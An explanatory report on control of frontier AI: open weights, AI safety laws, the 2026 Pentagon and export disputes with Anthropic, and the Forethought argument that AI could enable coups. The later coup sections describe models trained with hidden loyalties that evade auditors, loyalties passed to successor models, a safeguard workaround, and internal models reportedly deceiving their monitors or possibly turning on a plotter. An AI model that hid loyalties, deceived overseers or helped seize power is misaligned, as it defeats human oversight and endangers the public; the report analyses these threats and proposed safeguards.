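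Protections are most likely to bind a chief executive when they need the cooperation of someone the executive cannot dismiss. Stix and colleagues propose internal oversight bodies and tiered access to powerful models. At Anthropic, such bodies would restrain Dario Amodei only if they answered to directors he does not control. They would be weaker at SpaceX, where Elon Musk can replace most of the board.

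### The dispute over open weights

A developer can end its exclusive control by publishing the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and no company can take it away. This protects users against several of the pressures that closed developers and cloud providers can apply, because a business with its own copy can keep using it without the developer's permission and can move it to another data centre.

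The same features make release dangerous if the model can do serious harm. Criminals get the same file as careful laboratories. Ball notes that developers often cannot monitor how people use an open model, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will remain. If a developer discovers a new danger after release, it can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

Ball nevertheless judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the extra risk they added. The benefits he listed included competition, open science and the spread of technology, but he warned that the balance could change with more capable models. The extra risk depends largely on what people can already do without the new model. If similar weights are already public, withholding another set protects very little. One writer, at ai.rud.is, makes this argument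 about Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. The writer considers the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 equally capable, although the best open models are generally some months behind the best closed ones.

People who fear exclusive access and people who fear widespread misuse often disagree about whether it is worse to wrongly keep a model closed or to wrongly publish it. Keeping it closed leaves a few people in charge of it, but they can still publish it later, while publishing it can't be undone. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the model's dangers are uncertain and its owners face real outside checks. If the owners are the main danger, waiting gives them more time to use an advantage that nobody else has.

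The spread of Chinese open models in 2026 is good evidence that releasing model weights weakens developers' control. In November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were building on these models because they cost little, performed well and were easy to adapt. These companies can use capable AI without depending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Chinese developers cannot switch off copies running on American servers.

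The committee chairs see this as a security risk. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. An open model could contain flaws or hidden loyalties that its users cannot easily find, and a business that has built its products around one may be slow to replace it even after learning of a problem.

Users of open weights still depend on chips to run them and on the developer for new versions. The owner of a large data centre can do far more with the same weights than someone with one server. If China's developers stopped publishing their best models, by choice or on Beijing's orders, American companies could keep the versions they had but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

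## How far do governments control these assets, by law and by pressure?

Governments can direct AI companies through published rules, or pressure them by threatening their contracts, licences or reputation to get something that no rule requires. The main AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union make developers disclose risks and secure their models, but let companies decide who owns a developer and who gets compute. In 2026 the US government used much stronger measures against Anthropic, and two courts disagreed about whether they were lawful.

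### What the AI safety laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer of such models has over $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not punish whistleblowers.

Two of SB 53's provisions directly concern control. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so an executive's secret use of a model to influence an election would probably not qualify.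 The law requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic earned that much in under eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further in one respect, by requiring large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state has required this before.

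The EU AI Act covers smaller models, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and order the model off the EU market. The act does not apply to military or national security uses.

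None of these laws prevents one person from holding most of the votes in a developer or requires a cloud company to treat its customers equally. California's law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but does not require private owners to share their clusters.

### Competition law and the right to change cloud provider

Competition authorities can examine ownership and contracts, but mainly when a merger changes who controls a company or a dominant company abuses its position. Informal influence often meets neither test. In March 2025, when OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft's compute, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review the companies' partnership as a merger. It thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control.

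A January 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted, some control rights, and access to sensitive business information, while the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The report did not rule on whether these terms were legal.

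American law is stricter about foreign owners. A federal committee reviews foreign investments, and the president can block or undo one that threatens national security. This could stop a foreign state's front company from buying a developer, but it gives the government no say over an American founder's votes.

The EU's Data Act goes furthest in helping cloud customers change provider. Since September 2025 customers have been able to leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. From January 2027 providers may not charge for switching. The UK competition authority's July 2025 findings suggest that such rules might help. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, and Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. The authority recommended a further investigation that could let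 it impose rules on both companies. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether to treat their cloud services as gatekeepers, which would put them under the EU's strictest competition rules.

These rules help customers who want to leave a provider. A developer renting scarce chips usually wants to stay, but the provider may want the chips back. The Data Act would let the developer move its data elsewhere, but it would not provide 300,000 replacement chips or require SpaceX to renew a lease.

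| Rules | Ownership | Allocation of compute | Contract terms | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | No limits | No limits | No limits | Developers must disclose their security practices |
| EU AI Act | No limits | No limits | Few limits | Largest models need adequate protection |
| EU Data Act | No limits | No limits | Customers can leave at short notice | Not covered |
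| Competition law | Mergers that change control | Only if it abuses dominance | Only if they harm competition | Not covered |
| US foreign investment review | Foreign buyers only | No limits | Conditions on an approved deal | Conditions on an approved deal |

The US rule on remote access to chips restricts who may use compute, but it targets customers tied to China and other embargoed countries.

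Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that market power can become "private governance" where the law leaves gaps. A cloud company sets terms that affect many people who can't negotiate them. Marciniak thinks the danger is greatest when a service is essential, its provider is hard to replace, and the provider's decisions are opaque and can't be reviewed. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives limited help because it binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but generally doesn't let people bring claims against companies.

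### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, under contracts that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used a deployed model, change it or shut it down. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised no security concern about the limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

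That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated how AI would change surveillance. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Claude as too dangerous to use and the second would treat it as essential.

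Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth broadened the ban, saying that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

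Taken literally, this would have affected Anthropic's access to compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military, so they would have had to choose between their military contracts and renting chips to Anthropic. None is known to have cut Anthropic off. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic only from supplying certain sensitive national security systems.

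The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times the annual value of its Pentagon agreement. The potential loss was so large because most of it would come from other companies, which had far more to lose by offending the government than by dropping one AI supplier.

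### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, less than four weeks after the first announcement. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government should have heard from the company before acting.

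The entire justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that a hostile Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos.

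Lin did not require the government to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She objected mainly to the use of national security powers to punish a critic. She found that no law allowed Hegseth to order what she called a "secondary boycott" by military contractors.

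The second case went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, the court denied Anthropic's request to suspend the section 4713 designation (*Order*, 2026). The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against the risk of a court managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

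On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, even in good faith. The judges accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under the other statute, because its wording implies hostility. But they disagreed with her about why the government had acted, concluding that it did so because Anthropic had refused a contract term. They pointed out that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of its advocacy for AI safety.

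Each court had some evidence on its side. The department acted only after Anthropic rejected its terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit. However, a contract dispute explains why a buyer would stop buying more easily than it explains a ban on unrelated companies' business with Anthropic. That ban was at issue in the case before Lin but was not part of the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

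The appeals ruling gives officials a broad power. National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off customers who do not pay could now count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could use the designation against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. The ban covers the use of Claude "as part of the performance" of a contract, and it is unclear whether that includes, for example, a contractor's accounting software. Some contractors may remove Claude altogether to be safe, which would extend the ban's effect beyond what the statute covers.

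Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

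### The June export directive

While both cases were pending, the government used a different power, export control. On 12 June Anthropic received a directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It presumably had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

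Anthropic's account is the main evidence for what the directive contained. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a workaround. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models.

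A developer has an interest in playing down a flaw in its own product, and officials may have known something they did not share. But officials published no evidence that outsiders could check, and Anthropic described no similar order against a competitor.

According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government first allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June. Access began to return the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. What Anthropic changed or promised in return is not public.

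The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive was also far more effective than the February measures, which drove customers away from Anthropic but did not change its rules on surveillance and weapons. The June directive made two models unavailable to everyone within hours, and the restrictions ended before any court had ruled on them.

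### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Pressure on a company can also affect who runs it. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. NPR reported that the board concluded, citing input from the US government, that his return posed no national security risk, and that Trump claimed credit for his return.

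Huang apologised at a Senate hearing on 3 December for falling short of Nvidia's standards. He said the company had complied with export controls, but he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Senators indicated they would keep investigating.

The public evidence does not show that Trump caused the reinstatement. The board had the formal power to decide and good commercial reasons to want back the person who had built the company. It was also sensible to ask the government about a possible intelligence risk. But the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so its opinion of Nvidia's chief executive matters even though it has no formal say in who holds the job. Huang might also feel indebted to a president who says he saved his job, even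 if the president did little.

On 7 August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later, and Trump then praised him. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would become one of its largest shareholders, and Tan kept his job. The order of events suggests a bargain but does not prove one, especially since Intel badly needed money.

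### Governments as shareholders and partners

The US government bought about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with grants that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives it very little formal control. But Intel, which both designs and makes chips, depends on the government for subsidies and military orders. Intel's competitors also need export licences from the same government, which now profits when Intel does well.

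In the same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export control law forbids charging for licences. When Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, he set the government's share at 25%. In January 2026 the administration imposed this charge as a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, which avoided calling it a tax on exports.

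These payments give the government a financial reason to approve exports that it might otherwise refuse on security grounds. Few people are able to challenge the payments in court. Nvidia and AMD could have challenged the 15% charge, but both valued the licences more than a refund. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly note that governments depend on the companies they regulate for operations, investments and taxes.

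China has a longer history of such arrangements. Chinese state funds have bought "special management shares" in technology companies, typically about 1% of an important subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director or veto certain decisions. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. ByteDance has said its arrangement concerns only its services in China.

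The Chinese state got a bigger formal role with 1% of a subsidiary than the American government got with 9.9% of Intel. The American government came closer to the Chinese model in June 2025, two months before the Intel deal, when it took a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters. The Chinese government also needs formal rights less, because a company there has little hope of defeating it in court the way Anthropic defeated the American government in California.

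### Whether this pressure checks private power

Hegseth's case against Anthropic was that an elected government, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. This argument has considerable merit, because a company that refuses to let the military use its model for a lawful purpose is making public policy, and voters cannot remove Amodei. If a few developers come to supply capabilities that no state can match, governments will need some way to overrule them. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models.

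Much of this argument depends on whether the government had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The department could therefore end Anthropic's supposed veto by not renewing the contract, which Lin agreed it was free to do. Banning other companies from dealing with Anthropic did nothing more to free the military from Anthropic's conditions, and mainly made it riskier for the next supplier to refuse.

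The two disputed restrictions limited what officials could do to citizens and with weapons, so removing them would have given the government more freedom to act without making AI companies answer to anyone new. This is central to the second reading, in which pressure moves control from executives to officials whom no one reviews. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court on free-speech grounds, calls the designation obvious retribution in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026).

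Marciniak's four conditions for dangerous private power also apply fairly well to some of these officials. An American company needs the government's permission to export and cannot choose another government. The June directive took effect immediately, without a detailed explanation, and ended in talks whose terms are private.

Courts did review the February measures. A judge suspended most of them in under a month, and 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of competing AI companies filed briefs against the designation. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and its reported valuation rose above $900 billion during the dispute. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to benefit from a favourable ruling, and nine months after the designation the courts had still not settled whether it was legal. Review was weakest where the company complied or made a deal, as in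 the June directive and the revenue-sharing agreements, because nobody with a right to sue still had a strong reason to.

Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. The AI Act does offer a clearer route for models on the civilian market. The Commission can order a dangerous model withdrawn, but it must follow published criteria and let the provider respond. The provider can also appeal to the EU's courts. European governments have more freedom over military uses, which the act exempts.

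Such a procedure takes time, and officials who believed a model was about to help criminals break into hospitals or power stations would not want to wait. The law could instead let them suspend a model immediately for a short, fixed period, but require them to give a judge their evidence before extending it. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 18 days, which is long enough for a judge to hear the evidence.

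## Could control of compute or weights let a small group seize wider power?

The officials who put pressure on Anthropic in 2026 needed other people to carry out their orders, and judges could block some of those orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people and let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The paper, published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, is most concerned with plots by heads of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers.

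The argument, published in April 2025, concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. AI was well short of this at the time.

### The argument, premise by premise

A coup today depends on soldiers who obey, or who at least stay in their barracks. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains a military coup as an effort to convince every soldier that the others have already accepted it. This is why plotters seize radio stations, and why a small part of an army can win even if most of the troops prefer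 the old government.

Forethought's premise is that AI could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers, so their refusal to cooperate would no longer stop someone from seizing power. Replacing them with AI would also help a new ruler stay in power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because too much of society would not cooperate. A ruler with enough capable AI could manage without that cooperation. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries would no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to compete with each other.

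The loyalty in this premise can be open or secret. An AI system has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader above everyone else. For example, a president might insist that military robots, like existing weapons, follow the commander-in-chief without checking whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it.

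A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought describes how this could spread from a company to an army. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, which eventually help to design military systems.

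The remaining premise is that a few people may have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers, and a developer whose AI speeds up its research could pull ahead of the others. Within a company, executives could demand unrestricted use of a model that they keep from most employees. Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to detect, because outside auditors would have weaker AI than the people they audit.

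Compute matters most for replacing people with AI, since the number of AI workers depends on the number of chips. It also affects exclusive access, because a group with a thousand times as many chips has a large advantage over another group with the same model. Weights matter for loyalty, because whoever can retrain a model can change whom it obeys. Data centres keep the AI workers running, but their owners can obstruct a coup more easily than they can stage one. To stage one, a landlord or lender would still need a capable model and enough time to use the machines without interference.

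A president would not need to own compute, data centres or model weights to make an automated army obey one person. Doing so depends on political power over how the armed forces buy and program their systems, so spreading chip ownership more widely would do little to prevent it.

### From chips to AI workers

A hypothetical example shows how a stock of chips becomes a workforce. Models produce text in tokens, or word fragments, including text they write for themselves while working on a problem. The number of AI workers that can run at once is

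workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker.

Suppose someone controls 100,000 H100-equivalents, each producing 100 tokens a second, and that running one AI worker takes 20 tokens a second. They could run 100,000 × 100 ÷ 20, or 500,000 workers. The assumed chip speed is realistic, since a chip rented at $2 an hour would have to produce at least 111 tokens a second to match RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens. Twenty tokens a second is about 900 words a minute, roughly six times the speed of ordinary speech.

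| Assumptions changed tenfold | Fewest workers | Most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Tokens per second per worker | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Both speeds, in the direction that compounds the error | 5,000 | 50 million |
| All three | 500 | 500 million |

An AI worker that runs all year works 8,760 hours, nearly five times as many as a full-time employee who works 1,800. The 500,000 AI workers would therefore work as many hours as about 2.4 million people. But even someone who knows the exact number of chips could be wrong about both speeds, and the range is wide, from 5,000 workers, as many as a large company employs, to 50 million, more than the number of people who work in Germany.

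*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check by citing Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. On the assumptions above, the chips Anthropic was using in December 2025 could have run about 6 million, or 200 times as many. Much of the difference comes from Anthropic's choice to use chips for training models and serving customers too. The gap is still a reason to suspect that 20 tokens a second, or 100 per chip, is too generous for the largest models working on hard problems.

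Forethought's estimate is far higher, at 1 to 10 billion copies run by one AI project by 2030 if AI needed no more computation than a human brain, though elsewhere it refers more cautiously to "millions or billions". The formula gives 8.7 million workers for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If that compute tripled every year until the end of 2029, the formula would give about 700 million, even if efficiency did not improve.

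An executive would need only part of the fleet. One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was 17,400 H100-equivalents, enough for 87,000 workers in the example. A thief with a stolen model and two standard servers could run about 80. But these numbers don't measure ability, and 80 copies of a model that can find flaws no one else can find might be more dangerous than 87,000 copies of a model that everybody has.

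### How exclusive access was in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

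OpenAI quickly caught up with Anthropic in one area, cyber attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models had similar abilities. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defences. By 2 May, less than four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, according to gentic.news.

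Anthropic soon moved ahead again. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos completed that simulation in six of ten attempts, and another that no model had solved before in three of ten.

Epoch AI found a larger gap between the two companies, with GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of the trend. That would leave it about four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the models of a developer four months ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. This would help someone break into a network, but it is much less than the overwhelming advantage assumed in Forethought's scenarios.

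Rivals and testers could measure the lead only because Anthropic had announced the model, and they cannot do this with models that stay inside a company. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which retells the report, the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had just used one of these unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct a day after its release.

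The employees who favour keeping dangerous models internal are trying to prevent harm to the public, but withholding a model also gives insiders the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. So far this access does not seem to have narrowed to a few executives, since dozens of people knew enough to talk to a reporter.

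### Evidence for secret loyalties

The evidence for loyalty is weaker. Researchers have trained hidden loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who could only question the models failed to find them, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. These demonstrations were narrow, and showed much less than a model that looks for its own opportunities to help someone plotting to seize power.

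The paper's summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, also mentions a commercial model, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Outsiders noticed it soon after the model's release, so a loyalty meant to survive for years would have to be much better hidden.

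*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets three conditions for such a catastrophe. The model must be loyal in the way the plotter intended, it must hide this from its developer, and it must be capable and well placed enough to act. According to the essay, the first condition is nearly met, and the third should be met once AI can automate AI research. Concealment is the least certain because a developer can record a model's reasoning and cut off its private channels, which a government cannot do with a human spy.

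### Objections and replies

A model might refuse to help a small group seize power, though refusals should hinder an outsider who rents the model much more than an executive who controls its weights. Developers already train their models to reject harmful requests, but Forethought points out that staff also use versions without these safeguards, and that further training can remove them. Many of the necessary tasks are also innocent on their own, so a model may not refuse them. Lobbying is legal, for instance, and a defender has to find a software flaw before fixing it.

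Staff might also refuse to help, or tell outsiders. Davidson agrees that a company could not ask all its employees to keep quiet about a coup, and the leaks to Axios support this. But he argues that AI may replace the employees before the attempt. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and people reviewed less than 0.01% of what the agents did. People still set the main research directions and approve releases, so staff can still obstruct a plot. Frontier developers expect AI to be able to run the whole research and development process without people in 2027 or 2028.

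Rival developers also make it harder for a small group to seize power. Davidson thinks that even two independent developers would greatly reduce the risk, because their models could check each other for secret loyalties. For example, one company's AI could control a military robot while the other company's AI could shut it down. This would help because a plotter inside one company is unlikely to have corrupted the other's models too.

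The rivals would have to stay close to the leader, but according to the LessWrong essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead. If AI made a leader's research ten times faster, it would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in 40. Its rivals' research would presumably speed up too, but perhaps later. The evaluator METR, as cited by Pistillo and colleagues, estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving at about twice their earlier rate, probably in part because AI helps to build them.

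The state also has an army and can cut off the electricity. A company's AI workers stop when their data centres lose power, and the chips needed to run half a million of them are hard to hide. This is a good defence against most plots by a company, if the government notices in time. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and that a company could corrupt or hack the state's automated forces, or use robots to build its own forces in secret.

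All of these routes need far more automation than any country has. Davidson also admits that the technical task might be too hard. A company's general-purpose model would have to plant hidden control in hundreds of different military systems. Contractors and officers who already look for foreign spies would be checking the designs. If someone kept an old copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose the plot.

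None of this helps much against a head of state, who already commands the army and can demand loyal systems openly. Such a leader wouldn't necessarily need robots either. Forethought describes a slower route in which a leader uses cheap AI labour to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and replace officials who object.

A final objection is that the AI might betray the person using it to seize power. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a model able to hide its loyalty to a chief executive could also hide its disloyalty. A plotter who was 95% sure of the model would still be taking a 5% chance of handing power to the AI, and the heads of AI companies have less reason to take that risk because they already live comfortably. Davidson answered that a company willing to deploy the model widely would already have accepted most of that risk. He conceded that a plotter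 would want to rush AI into the armed forces, and that fear of misaligned AI would discourage this.

Filan's objection has become stronger since then. According to Daily Sabah, the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, which is a reason not to rely on one in a coup. But this risk deters only people who take it seriously. Forethought notes that a coup with a misaligned AI might well succeed at first, until the AI removed the new ruler.

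### The probabilities Davidson gives

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, about the same as his estimate for a takeover by AI itself, but he called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports a 10% estimate over the next 30 years, without naming a country. Davidson thinks the danger is greater in China and Russia, where leaders have already removed many of the usual checks on their power.

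Davidson considers some developments fairly likely, such as a handful of companies building superhuman AI with few checks on their chief executives. He is less sure that any of them would take an outrageous step, or that it would work. A 40% chance for each of these two gives 16% overall, while 20% each would give 4% and 60% each would give 36%. Allowing for the earlier developments lowers the 16% to around 10%. He also wonders whether to raise the total, because a company and a president could each attempt a coup by a different route.

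No one has the data to settle which of these inputs is right. The 10% is best read as meaning that Davidson takes the danger about as seriously as he takes AI takeover.

### Comparing the proposed safeguards

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Whom it restrains most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that obey the law and refuse to insert secret loyalties | Forethought | Users who cannot retrain the model | The law may be unclear, or may permit the act |
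| Audits of weights, training data and code | Forethought | Company leaders and spies | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company |
| Logs of what staff tell AI researchers to do | *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* | Company insiders | A leader may control the logs |
| Standard reports to government on how far AI runs a developer's research | Pistillo and colleagues | Company leaders | No protection against a head of state |
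| Warnings to government before internal use, and joint emergency plans | Stix and colleagues | Company leaders | The company decides what to disclose |
| Military AI from several developers, under several commanders | Forethought | Heads of state and any single company | Weak if one developer is far ahead |
| Sharing powerful models with staff, auditors and lawmakers from all parties | Forethought | Anyone seeking exclusive access | More people could misuse or leak them |

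Monitoring people looks easier than monitoring AI, because a plotter would probably have to instruct automated researchers in ordinary language, which would be much easier to read than the work of a superhuman model. The LessWrong essay also estimates that only about 25 people are high-priority suspects, or 500 to 2,000 if all relevant company insiders are included. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. Both methods require auditors to see the real logs and the real model, so they depend on effective controls on the executives who hold them.

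Sharing capabilities is the most direct remedy for exclusive access, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from criminals. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking skills first to those who protect critical systems, and limiting weapons design to government, supervised by several separate bodies. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview roughly followed the proposal for hacking skills, although a private company chose the recipients.

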